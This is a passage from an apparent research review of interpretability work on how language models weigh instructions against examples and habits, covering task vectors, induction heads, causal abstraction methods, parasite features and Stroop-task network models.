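Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used a simpler method. They ran a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and saved the state at the last arrow in a middle layer. They then ran "Corn →" with no examples and substituted the saved state at its arrow, which should give "Yellow". This gave about 80–90% of the accuracy the model reaches with examples in the prompt. With neither examples nor the saved state, accuracy was 10–20%.

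They also put the two sources of task information in conflict by showing the model examples of one task and inserting the vector for another.

| Task in the examples | Task of the inserted vector | Accuracy on the vector's task |
|---|---|---|
| Give the next letter | Give the capital letter | 77% |
| Give the last item in a list | Give the first item | 78% |
| Give the past tense | Give the "-ing" form | 95% |

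Later layers could still attend to the examples, but the model mostly followed the vector. This supports the idea that an early state determines the task and the rest of the network carries it out. However, the substitution overwrote everything at that position, so it cannot show whether an ordinary run with mixed evidence represents one task there or two.

A task vector may also contain information about likely outputs, not just the task. When Hendel and colleagues decoded the vector for "give the capital of this country", the top token was "Paris", and "Madrid" and "London" were in the top ten. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often encode the kind of word to output, although this information alone could not reproduce the vectors' effect.

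How the vectors form is still unclear. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples before it. Good accuracy doesn't prove that a vector carries everything the model inferred, since two different distributions can have the same top answer. In *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026), Kwon, Choi and Sohn compared the next-token distribution produced by a vector with the one produced by the examples themselves. For four existing types of vector, accuracy tended to be higher when the two distributions were closer.

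### Instructions, examples and copying

The Bayesian formula combines all the evidence about the task in one calculation. If a network did the same, an instruction and a set of examples that specify the same task should produce the same internal state. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this by extracting function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city".

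The vectors raised accuracy on prompts without instructions from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But the vectors for the two types of prompt came mostly from different heads. The lists of the 20 most influential heads for each type had only seven in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and four in Llama 3.1 8B. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two types of prompt activate different, partly overlapping mechanisms, though they accept that another method might find a common representation.

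This matters for overrides in which an instruction conflicts with the pattern in earlier turns, as in Camassa and Shiller's scripted conversations. If largely separate heads process the two kinds of evidence, the network may not combine them into a single task state. It could form two task states whose effects combine only later.

Camassa and Shiller suggested a different division, between circuits that copy tokens and more abstract representations of the task. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied the heads that a contest between the two would involve. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that it will follow again. If "Marie Curie" appears early in a text, an induction head would raise the score of "Curie" after the next "Marie". Function vector heads are those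 that Todd and colleagues' procedure identifies.

Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of induction heads with the top 2% of heads that carry task information in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The two sets had no overlap in seven models and 5–15% overlap in the others. But heads' scores for the two types were correlated, so ablating the top induction heads could also remove heads that carry task information. They therefore ablated each type while keeping the top heads of the other.

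In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way reduced accuracy on tasks taught by examples about as little as removing random heads did, while removing function vector heads reduced it substantially. But in all but the smallest models, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function vector heads on how much better the model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This difference shrank as models grew.

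These two separate tests gave opposite results, which is better evidence of distinct mechanisms than Jin and colleagues' paired shares of context and memory answers. The mechanisms are related, though, because many function vector heads in the Pythia models started out as induction heads. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 in training, and function vector heads at about step 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt did not test prompts on which copying and the inferred task call for different answers, so it is still a conjecture that the two types of head compete.

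### A mixture of tasks in one vector

It is hard to check whether a large model's internal state matches the Bayesian formula, because nobody knows the right probabilities. Yan, Yang and Zhong avoided this problem in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) by training small transformers on artificial data. In one experiment, each training sequence was a series of rolls of one of three loaded dice. The network had to predict the next roll without being told which die was used, and the researchers could calculate the exact probability of each die after every roll.

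In the middle layers, the network's state was close to a sum:

state ≈ average state + (w₁ × vector for die 1) + (w₂ × vector for die 2) + (w₃ × vector for die 3) + vector for the latest roll

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1 and closely followed the exact probabilities of the three dice. When Yan and colleagues set the weights to random values, the network's predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture of the three dice's odds. The discrepancy between the two fell from 0.11 to 0.03, where 0 means identical distributions.

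The weights in the formula can be real quantities inside a network, and changing them changes the output. A network that assigns 60% probability to one die and 40% to the other represents this as a single point between two vectors, and nothing at that stage corresponds to two processes.

The same networks could also learn a second way to infer a task. Yan and colleagues trained some on three common tasks and a varying number of rare ones. With few rare tasks, a network treated an unfamiliar die as one of the dice from its training, but with many, it learned to use statistics from the sequence itself, such as how often each face had come up. The network represented these statistics in a part of its state nearly at right angles to the task vectors.

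The researchers then subtracted each part of the state in turn. They subtracted more of the second part than was there, which reversed it. The table shows the percentage of the benefit of context that the network lost. A loss above 100% means the network did worse than if it had gained nothing from the context.

| Data | Task vectors disrupted: familiar tasks | Task vectors disrupted: new tasks | Second part disrupted: familiar tasks | Second part disrupted: new tasks |
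|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

(In a Markov chain, the probability of each symbol depends on the one before it.) The result is a strong double dissociation between recognising a familiar task and learning a new one, in networks whose training history is known. It may bear on prompts that redefine words. A prompt that says "hot" means cold sets an unfamiliar task, and a model that handled it only by recognising familiar tasks would answer with the ordinary meaning.

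The evidence from full-sized models is weaker. Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct statements in the voice of one of three personas and estimated the weight on that persona from a hidden state. That weight rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 with 128. They had no exact probabilities to compare the estimates with and did not intervene on the weights. They also leave open what happens to the task representation in the last layers, where Rana's successful and failed bans diverge.

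Larger models can at least produce mixed outputs. *Everything Everywhere All at Once: LLMs can In-Context Learn Multiple Tasks in Superposition* (2024) put examples of several tasks in one prompt. The models assigned probability to the answers for several of the tasks at once, and weighted averages of task vectors could reproduce this effect.

### How much should an instruction count?

A Bayesian reader should sometimes give an instruction less than full weight. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, work out how much less. They treat a description of a task as a prior with two properties. Specificity is how narrowly the description pins down the task, and reliability is the probability p that it is about the right task at all:

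prior given the description = p × (prior the description implies) + (1 − p) × (prior without it)

They measure a description's value by the number of examples that would reduce the prediction error equally. In their main illustration, the task is a hidden list of five numbers, which the description gives to within about 0.1. If the description is certain to be relevant, it is worth about 106 examples. If there is a 10% chance that it concerns some other task, it is worth only 4.7, and making the description more specific barely helps. Examples can show that the description is relevant, so once the reader has seen 100 of them, it is worth a further 83.5 examples.

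Training could be one source of overrides. Nguyen and colleagues trained small transformers on data in which 10% of descriptions were irrelevant. The networks still gave descriptions a weight of about 0.88 even when every description in the test was relevant. A language model that has read many instructions that people ignored might similarly discount one that its user means seriously.

But this kind of discounting cannot explain all of language models' failures. In another test, the prompt listed a few numbers scattered around an unknown mean and asked for the next one. A description gave the prior for the mean, such as "mean 510 and standard deviation 10", which specified exactly how much to rely on it. For an ideal predictor, the most specific descriptions were worth about 35 examples. Without written reasoning, all five models tested, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, got less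 than a third of that value from them. With reasoning, four of six models predicted nearly as well as the ideal.

When the prompt gave a 10% chance that the description was wrong, the description's ideal value fell to 5.0 examples. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 matched this value with reasoning, but without reasoning the value was only about 1 example.

The prompt left little doubt about what the description meant, so these models could go wrong without inferring a different task. They combined the evidence badly, and writing out the steps mostly corrected the error. A defender of task inference can say that a model approximates Bayes' rule imperfectly, but then the formula no longer predicts which instructions will fail unless someone also specifies the imperfections. Estimating a mean is also very different from obeying a ban, so the result may not apply to prohibitions.

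### Where the accounts make different predictions

In its simplest form, task inference predicts that the network forms a task state early and then computes one answer, while competition predicts that two answers persist into the late layers. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports the first pattern in Llama3-70B. The model had to continue sequences of arbitrary words that followed the rule ABA or ABB. Patching showed that middle layers determined whether the next item would be an A or a B, and later layers looked up which word that was. But none of these prompts set the rule against a conflicting habit, so competition would not predict a second answer here either.

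The accounts can also differ in how they combine predictions. Averaging over tasks mixes their probabilities, while opposed components add their logits, which amounts to multiplying probabilities and rescaling them. For example, "beans" might be the banned word, "secret" the obvious substitute, and "tea" a passable answer either way.

| Word | Completing the phrase | Obeying the ban | Equal mixture | Logits added |
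|---|---|---|---|---|
| beans | 89% | 1% | 45% | 32% |
| tea | 10% | 10% | 10% | 36% |
| secret | 1% | 89% | 45% | 32% |

Adding the logits makes the compromise the most probable word, even though none of the combined distributions ranks it first, whereas a mixture leaves it at 10%. Yan and colleagues' dice networks behaved like the mixture. The networks' state was a sum of vectors, but later layers can turn such a sum into mixed probabilities, and the researchers prove that two more layers are enough.

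The contrast disappears when each task has exactly one answer. In the first example, the logarithms of 9 and 30 are 2.2 and 3.4, so the log-odds of "beans" are 2.2 − 3.4 = −1.2, a probability of 23%. Two components, one raising the log-odds by 2.2 and the other lowering them by 3.4, would give the same figure. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their additive formula to questions of this type, in which each persona called for a definite yes or no. The formula predicted well how many examples it took to switch the model's answers to the persona's (a correlation of 0.97), but opposed components could follow the same formula.

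Existing findings divide between the accounts:

| Study | Result | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | The instruction sets a direction in the middle layers before the answer appears | Task inference |
| Camassa and Shiller | Saying that earlier replies were scripted raised compliance in five of six models | Task inference |
| Jiao and colleagues | Middle layers encode both the right rule and the wrong one | Two live hypotheses about the task |
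| Rana | The banned word gains probability in late layers even when the ban goes on to work | Competition |
| Rana | In 27% of failures, the ban made the word more likely | Neither, unless there is a third task |
| Goel and colleagues | After a harmful statement, the model chose between two options at chance | Interference, since no obvious task has a random letter as its answer |

Rana's curve also allows a rough check. If the ban always left a 45% weight on completing the phrase, it would reduce the word's probability to 45% of what it was without the ban. Words that started at 100%, 50% and 0% would end up at 45%, 22% and 0%, but the curve gives 45%, 17% and 5%. The 17% fits if completion is a less likely task when the phrase is less familiar. The 5% does not fit any mixture of completing and obeying, because neither task would produce the word.

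### Rival hypotheses about the task

The conflict disappears most completely when the model infers a single task. If it treats "Spill the ___" only as a phrase to complete, no process needs to compute a permitted word, so the late layers contain no competing answer to outweigh. In that case, the model has misread the prompt, or at least read it differently from the user.

When the model gives weight to two tasks, there may still be a conflict between the tasks' predictions. The formula contains a separate prediction for each task, so a network that followed it step by step would compute both "beans" and a substitute, then combine them using the weights. If researchers could change either prediction without disturbing the other, this would be process conflict. But a network can produce the right mixture without going through those steps.

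Even so, having rival hypotheses about the task is different from having rival aims. Someone who hears "turn left" from a person facing them may be unsure whose left is meant, without being torn about whether to comply. This comparison works well for scripted conversations, where 50 replies of "EU" make the request ambiguous, but it is less convincing for "Do not use the word 'beans' anywhere in your answer", which is clear to any competent reader.

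Asking the model which task it was doing would not settle whether it had inferred a different one. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave four models of 24 to 72 billion parameters 100 or 200 labelled examples of a rule, enough to identify it uniquely. The models often labelled new cases accurately but stated the rule wrongly, typically by including irrelevant attributes. A model may therefore act on a task that it cannot describe. It also seems possible for a model to describe a task without acting on it, as when Hermes-4 70B wrote that its answer should be "USA" and then gave "EU".

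Inferring a different task explains an override only if something other than the output shows which task the model inferred, because any output is the right answer to some task. Yan and colleagues had this evidence for their dice, since they calculated the probabilities from the rolls. Nobody has measured the equivalents of the 9 and the 30 for real bans.

The two modes of inference suggest how task inference could itself involve competing processes. If a prompt redefines a word, one mechanism might identify a familiar question while another infers the new rule from the prompt, leading to different answers. Yan and colleagues showed that such mechanisms can be disrupted separately, but they tested them on different sequences rather than on a single prompt that required both.

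## What would make two processes count as two?

One way to test whether two processes are distinct is to change one and see whether the other stays the same. Woodward (2002) argues in *What Is a Mechanism?* that it should be possible, at least in principle, to change how any one part of a mechanism behaves without changing how the others do. If changing one supposed part always changes another, the proposed division is wrong.

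In Woodward's example, gravity pulls a block down a slope while friction holds it back. Greasing the slope reduces the friction but not the pull of gravity, so the two are separate even though the block has only one acceleration. Two processes could likewise produce a single next-token distribution.

The change has to be an intervention in the strict sense, meaning that it affects the outcome only through the thing changed. A falling barometer tends to precede a storm because low air pressure causes both. Setting the needle at random would be an intervention on the barometer, and it would have no effect on the weather. Lowering the air pressure would not be one, because it would bring on a storm by a route other than the needle. Rewording a prompt is like lowering the air pressure. Telling a model to "ignore the context" might alter the context answer, the memory answer and the choice between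 them at once, so researchers have to change the activations directly.

Philosophers disagree about how far this independence extends. Hausman and Woodward base their argument in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (1999) on the idea that causes can be used to manipulate their effects, and they restate it in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004). Cartwright, in *Modularity*, counts them among those who hold that all causal systems are modular, and replies that causality can exist without modularity. If Cartwright is right, parts of a network could be real causes even if nobody could change them separately. They still would not count as process conflict as defined here, because that requires two processes that researchers can manipulate separately.

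### Matching a network to a simpler model

To apply Woodward's test to a language model, researchers first have to say which activations make up each part. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) provides a general theory for doing so. It starts from the fact that we already know every low-level detail of a network, including its weights, but lack a simpler algorithm that describes the same causes and effects.

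In this theory, a causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one. The network is a causal model with a variable for every activation, and the proposed algorithm is another with far fewer variables. An *alignment* assigns each of the algorithm's variables a group of activations and a way of reading its value from them. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if intervening on those activations always has the same effect as making the matching change in the algorithm.

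In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores the result, and then adds the third. To test this, a researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then takes the activations that supposedly store the partial sum in the second run and copies them into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12.

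This swap is called an *interchange intervention*. *Interchange accuracy* is the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so swapping whole neurons may not work. *Distributed alignment search* instead adjusts a rotation of the activations until swapping the values along certain directions has the predicted effect. Minder and colleagues adapted this method to find the switch in Llama.

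Suppose two neurons have the values (3, 1) in one run and (6, 0) in the other, and the variable is the difference between them. Swapping only the difference in the first run changes it from 2 to 6 and keeps the sum at 4, so the new values are (5, −1). Swapping either neuron alone would change the sum as well.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network that had learned to detect when the objects in two pairs matched in both pairs or differed in both. An obvious algorithm for this is to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results. Researchers found no groups of neurons that corresponded to the intermediate results, but after rotating the activations they found directions that did.

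### Two models of the same answer

Suppose a prompt states that the capital of France is London, asks for the capital, and tells the model which source to use. One causal model of this case has a single intermediate variable, the balance of evidence:

B = support for "London" − support for "Paris"

answer = "London" if B is above 0, otherwise "Paris"

The other has three:

C = the city given in the context

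M = the city learned in training

S = the source that the instruction names

answer = C if S is "context", M if S is "memory"

Both models can give the same answers to every prompt of this kind. To tell them apart, a researcher can start with S set to "context", so that the network answers "London". The researcher replaces the memory answer with "Rome", copied from a run about Italy, then leaves "Rome" in place and changes S to "memory". The table shows how to interpret some possible results.

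| Answer after changing M | Answer after also changing S | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| London | Rome | The network has a separate memory answer, which it uses only when S selects it |
| London | Paris | The edited activations do not supply the memory answer, or another part of the network restores it |
| Rome | Rome | The edit affects the output whatever the value of S |
| London | Neither city | The edits may have damaged the computation |

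The first row would be hard to reconcile with the balance model, because "Rome" appears nowhere in the prompt and changing B can only move the answer between "London" and "Paris". A defender could replace B with a score for every city, but then the edit would add to the score for "Rome" even without a change to S. If "London" had a score of 5 and the edit gave "Rome" a score of 3, "Rome" would already have a probability of about 12%. With a strict selector, its probability would stay near zero. Researchers should therefore record probabilities as well as answers.

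Researchers would also need to run the test in the other direction, changing the context answer to "Madrid" while S is set to "memory". The model's answer should stay "Paris" until S changes, and then become "Madrid". Without this test, they would have shown only that one of the two answers is separate.

To show that a network holds two incompatible answers at once, the researcher also has to make the edit after the look-up, by replacing the retrieved answer, "Paris". Changing the network's representation of France to that of Italy isn't enough, because this would eventually produce "Rome" even if the network looked up the capital only after S had selected memory. Such a network would have two routines but would never hold two incompatible answers at once.

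A ban on "Paris" needs a different causal model because the prompt supplies no alternative answer. The variables could be the habitual answer and the forbidden word, with a rule that the network gives the habitual answer unless the two match. Changing the forbidden word to "London" should then bring back "Paris". Changing the habitual answer to "Rome" should produce "Rome", since the ban doesn't cover it.

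Once an alignment works on prompts that the network answers correctly, researchers can use it to examine overrides. If the instruction says to use the context but S has the value "memory", the instruction never set the selector. If S has the value "context" and the network still gives the memory answer, "Paris", the selector had the right value but didn't determine the output. Only the second case fits the description of a habit overpowering an instruction.

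A one-variable model can also be too weak for any experiment to refute. Pîslar and colleagues tested a model of addition whose only intermediate variable was the complete sum. Its interchange accuracy was perfect at every layer because it left the steps in between unspecified. A model whose only variable is the whole next-token distribution would succeed for the same reason. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* uses the term "Re-description Fallacy" for treating a description such as "next-token prediction" as if it settled a question about causal mechanisms.

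### How close existing experiments come

Minder and colleagues had most of the methods needed for this test. They replaced the memory answer by copying activations from a question about Italy, and they could switch the model between memory and context with a single direction. But they changed each source's answer only in prompts that told the model to use that source, so they never changed the answer that the instruction excludes, as the test requires.

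Goel and colleagues came close to the second step. When they weakened the refusal feature, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the correct option again, so the information had been available. But they did not replace the correct answer with a different one while the refusal feature was active. Thavarasa and Sukumar found a state that behaves like S, since changing it made the model follow the other branch of a rule. But both possible outputs were written in the prompt, so neither was a memory answer.

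Jin and colleagues' attention-blocking experiments show that the false capital and the country's name affect the answer in different ways. But blocking a source removes information without replacing it, so self-repair could distort the results.

### Alignments that do the work themselves

Even the result in the first row would mean little if the alignment had created the structure it was supposed to reveal. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this is a real danger. If researchers may use any reversible function to translate activations into variables, they can align any algorithm with any network that meets five conditions:

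1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations can produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
5. The network gives the right answers.

The second condition explains much of the result. If a layer's activations still identify the entire input, a sufficiently complicated function can recover the input, compute the algorithm's output, and find activations that make the network produce that output. The function then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to respond to the activations it receives.

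Sutter and colleagues tested this on the task with two pairs of objects. When they used rotations, interchange accuracy fell sharply in the network's third layer, which suggests that the intermediate results were no longer available there in a simple form. With a more complicated function, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers, and it was above 80% even in an untrained network with random weights.

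They then tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on name-completion sentences like the ones about John and Mary. The proposed algorithm first works out the order of the names and then uses it to choose one. Interchange accuracy was 100% in models with random weights. Rotations gave a nearly perfect alignment only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, which could do the task.

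Some attempts failed. Accuracy stayed near 50% for an algorithm that stored the first object and then computed the answer in one step, apparently because the function was not complicated enough to find that object in the activations. Accuracy was also low when the test sentences used names that were not in the examples used to fit the alignment. The theorem guarantees that an alignment exists for the inputs considered, but it doesn't guarantee that researchers can find one that works on other inputs.

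In the "Paris" case, an unrestricted search could therefore find C, M and S in a network that had no such variables, so high interchange accuracy needs a baseline, such as the same method's accuracy on a network with random weights.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Trouble can also arise without complicated functions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found perfect implementations of two algorithms in one tiny network, and also counted how many explanations the usual criteria allow. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or". It contained 85 different subnetworks that could each do the whole task alone, and each subnetwork had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical operations.

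They also started from the two algorithms, searched for places where the network might implement them, and found 159 perfect alignments. Many of these differed only in which neurons they used, so they do not represent 159 different algorithms.

The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted subnetworks rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one.

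Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, at least for up to four operations. Language models learn a vast range of tasks, which might narrow the possibilities further, but they are too large for anyone to list every explanation. The researchers also found 3,209 working subnetworks in the last layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones and was larger than those trained on logical operations.

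This weakens any argument that infers two processes just because a two-process model fits. A researcher also has to show that models without separate C and M variables fit worse, leaving aside the trivial one-variable model, which fits everything.

### Parasite features

Requiring simple alignments does not completely remove the danger. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a linear alignment can join two directions that are unrelated in the network's own computation. One direction distinguishes the inputs, and the other changes the output. Swapping values along a line between them makes the first appear to control the second.

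Their main example is a rule that English doesn't have, in which a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine subject takes "are". Suppose the first number in a vector records gender and the second pushes the verb towards the plural. "The man" gives (0, 0) and "the woman" gives (10, 0), since both are singular. If the alignment uses the direction halfway between the two axes, swapping the values along it moves "the man" to (5, 5). The second number is now 5, although it was 0 for both subjects. If anything above 4 produces a plural verb, the model outputs "are", and the experiment appears to show that gender controls the verb.

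The researchers found alignments of this kind in Pythia-1b, a model that handles ordinary agreement well. They used a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two dimensions. Rotations alone had a weaker effect, but they proved that rotations can also produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

Their second example is more worrying because the proposed algorithm is plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might use a variable that records whether to carry a one. If it does, swapping in the value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found an alignment under which such swaps reliably had the predicted effect.

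Further tests suggested that the model did not use this variable. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while a second, orthogonal direction raised or lowered the answer by ten. The same method could also link the carry to changes of other sizes, which make no arithmetical sense. Removing both directions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Self-repair could hide some of the damage, but such a small drop is still strong evidence that the model relied little on them.

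A parasite feature could also be mistaken for a selector. Its value would differ between "Ignore the context" and "Only listen to the context", and changing that value would change the answer. These two properties also make the direction in layer 16 of Llama look like a controller. To rule out a parasite, researchers could remove the direction and check whether the instruction stops affecting the answer. They could also map the output at each point around it. For the genuine feature that matches singular subjects with singular verbs, ordinary prompts already lay in the region that produces the correct verb, whereas for the parasites all the prompts lay together in a region where the output did not change.

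The test with "Rome" should be harder for a parasite to pass than a test of the selector alone. The parasites in these experiments linked a distinction between two kinds of input to a shift in the output. A memory answer can have hundreds of values, more than one pair of directions could supply. If an alignment fitted on some countries produced the right capitals for others, an accidental connection would be an unlikely explanation.

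### What makes one alignment better than another?

One reply to these objections is to allow only simple alignments. Geiger, Harding and Icard see some justification for allowing only linear ones, because information that a linear function can extract is probably easy for later layers to use. They know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a non-linear alignment. But small networks sometimes store information non-linearly, so the restriction could lead researchers to miss real processes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* concludes that there is no principled way to decide how complicated an alignment may be.

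Geiger, Harding and Icard put more weight on generalisation. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even when the alignment is very complicated, but say that some such claims don't explain much. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces have the same expression, and can compare the results. If the child is using a general algorithm, that algorithm should also work with arrows that point up or down. If the child fails with arrows, the algorithm at best describes how the child handles shapes and faces.

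They cite evidence that this works for language models. Variables located with linear alignments helped predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices that used another currency. Similarly, an alignment for C, M and S should work for facts about authors as well as capitals, and for instructions worded in new ways. Testing it on new prompts of the same type is not enough, because the alignments in *Parasite Features* also worked on held-out examples.

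Even with these requirements, the best description of a language model depends on what someone wants to explain. The next-token distribution is enough to predict the answer to a single prompt. A developer who wants to know whether a model that answers "London" could still answer "Paris" needs a description that represents the answer from memory separately. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* compares competing explanations of a network to the two standard formulations of classical mechanics, which assume different basic entities but make identical predictions.

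The number of processes still isn't a matter of taste, because once researchers have chosen the variables and the permitted alignments, they can test whether the network gives "Rome" at the second step. Their aims determine whether this is the right experiment to run and how many failures they can tolerate before they reject the model.

### One process for some prompts, two for others

An interchange accuracy of 70% could mean that the algorithm describes every run poorly, or that it describes some runs very well and is wrong about the rest. Pîslar and colleagues therefore allow the algorithm to vary with the input. Their method sorts inputs into groups, each with its own causal model, and assigns any that fit none of the detailed models to the trivial one. They measure the strength of a combined hypothesis by the percentage of inputs that get a detailed model.

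In one experiment, GPT-2 small learned to evaluate logical expressions built from two true-or-false values, with 64 possible inputs. When the researchers required perfect interchange accuracy within each group, no single detailed model covered more than half the inputs, but one combination of two models covered 75% and another covered 88%. When they lowered the required accuracy to 80%, each model could cover every input alone, so combining them no longer helped.

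The number of processes can also depend on which layer is examined. In the addition task, the network represented the three numbers separately up to layer 4, and by layer 11 only the total remained. The change between those layers was gradual, and each of the partial sums fitted the results of some of the swaps. A language model could likewise hold separate answers from context and from memory in its middle layers and a single combined result in its last layer.

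A claim that there are two processes may also need to specify the prompt. When a prompt contained both the true capital and a false one, GPT-2 XL copied the true capital from the text, so an explanation that includes a separate answer from memory might describe those runs badly. The same explanation might suit prompts that contain only the false capital. Rana's failed bans also varied, since the ban made the forbidden word less likely in some cases and more likely in others.

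Pîslar and colleagues assigned inputs to models according to which swaps had succeeded. With enough candidate models, this kind of sorting could make almost any network appear to switch between algorithms. To show that some overrides involve two processes and others only one, researchers would need a rule that sorts new prompts into the two groups before testing, perhaps based on how familiar the fact is or how the question is worded.

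## What do network models of the Stroop task show?

Psychologists modelled conflict within a single network long before researchers looked for competing attention heads in transformers. They usually modelled the Stroop task, which J. Ridley Stroop published in 1935. Participants see colour words in coloured ink, such as the word "green" in red ink, and must either read the word or name the ink colour.

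Reading a colour word takes about 350 to 450 milliseconds, and naming a colour takes about 200 milliseconds longer. The ink colour has almost no effect on reading. When people name the ink colour, however, a conflicting word slows them by about 100 milliseconds, and a matching word speeds them up by 20 to 50 milliseconds. Psychologists mostly study this delay in correct answers, whereas a language model that overrides an instruction gives a wrong answer.

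*On the Control of Automatic Processes* (Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland, 1990) rejected two common explanations of the Stroop effect. One was that the word interferes with naming the colour because it reaches the response stage first. If so, a colour shown early enough should interfere with reading the word, but an experiment that showed the colour 400 milliseconds before the word found no interference.

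The other explanation was that reading is automatic, while naming colours requires attention. Evidence against this came when researchers taught people to call arbitrary shapes by colour names. After one day of practice, the colour of a shape interfered with naming the shape, but the shape had no effect on naming the colour, so colour naming looked automatic. After 20 days, the shapes interfered strongly with colour naming. The interference depended on how much practice people had had at each task compared with the other.

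### Two pathways with unequal practice

Cohen and colleagues built a network with one pathway for colours and one for words. In each pathway, input units feed intermediate units, and both sets of intermediate units feed the same two response units, "red" and "green". Two task-demand units represent the instructions to name the colour and to read the word.

Each unit adds up its inputs, weighted by the strength of the connections, and converts the total into an activity between 0 and 1:

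activity = 1 / (1 + exp(−total input))

This curve is steep when the total input is near 0 and almost flat when it is well below 0. Without an instruction, the intermediate units start with an input of −4, on the flat part. The colour-naming unit adds 4 to the input of every intermediate unit in the colour pathway, which moves them to the steep part, where a stimulus changes their output much more. Because it adds the same amount to each unit, it carries no information about which colour is present.

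The table shows how one intermediate unit in each pathway responds to its own word or colour, using connection strengths that the network learned.

| Pathway | Input from the stimulus | Activity with the task unit on | Activity with the task unit off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 2.63 | 0.50 → 0.93 | 0.02 → 0.20 |
| Colour | 2.20 | 0.50 → 0.90 | 0.02 → 0.14 |

The word pathway therefore stays partly active when the network names colours. Its connections to the response units are also stronger than the colour pathway's, so a conflicting word still has some effect on the response.

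The word pathway is stronger because Cohen and colleagues presented word patterns ten times as often as colour patterns during training. They trained the network with backpropagation, which adjusts connections to reduce errors and which developers also use to train language models. Each training example contained a word or a colour but never both, so the network had no practice with conflicting words and colours.

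When the researchers presented a word and an ink colour together, the network reproduced the main human results. It read words faster than it named colours, ink colour barely affected reading, and conflicting words slowed colour naming more than matching words sped it up. This last result occurs because the curve relating a unit's input to its activity flattens near the top, so extra support raises the activity of the right response less than equal opposition lowers it.

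The researchers then added an untrained pathway for naming shapes. At first, colours interfered with shape naming, so the colour pathway that had looked controlled next to reading now looked automatic. After 2,520 exposures to each shape, the number people received over 20 days, shapes interfered with colour naming instead.

The network did not match all the human data. When two pathways were about equally strong, people showed substantial interference in both directions, but the network showed little. Showing a word well before the colour reduced interference in people but increased it in the network.

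Another simulation is closer to a ban on a word. People naming pictures of animals are slowed less by a printed animal name if that name is never a correct answer in the experiment. Cohen and colleagues reproduced this by giving the response units for those names a small negative bias. An instruction could therefore act on particular answers as well as on a whole pathway, although a bias this small weakens an answer without excluding it.

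Nothing in the network compares the response with the instruction. The task-demand units are ordinary units whose connections work like all the others. They are still a controller, because their state varies with the instruction and changes which pathway has more influence on the response. They only bias the competition between pathways, because the strength of each pathway still matters when the instruction stays the same. The researchers set the task-demand units themselves, so the model does not explain how a person turns an instruction into the right internal state.

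### Putting a number on conflict

The 1990 model also doesn't explain how people know when to concentrate harder. *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* (Botvinick, Braver and colleagues, 2001) proposes that the brain monitors conflict and uses it to adjust control. This was meant to avoid a homunculus, an imaginary person inside the head who knows when to step in.

Botvinick and colleagues used a 1994 version of the Stroop network in which signals run both ways between layers and the response units inhibit each other. They defined conflict as the simultaneous activity of units that inhibit each other, and measured it with a quantity called Hopfield energy:

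energy = −(sum over pairs of units of: activity of one × activity of the other × strength of the connection between them)

Inhibitory connections have negative strengths, so the minus sign in the energy formula makes the energy positive when two competing units are active together. If the strength is −1 and each pair counts once, the energy of two response units is the product of their activities. Activities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an energy of 0.25, activities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09, and the energy is zero if either unit is inactive.

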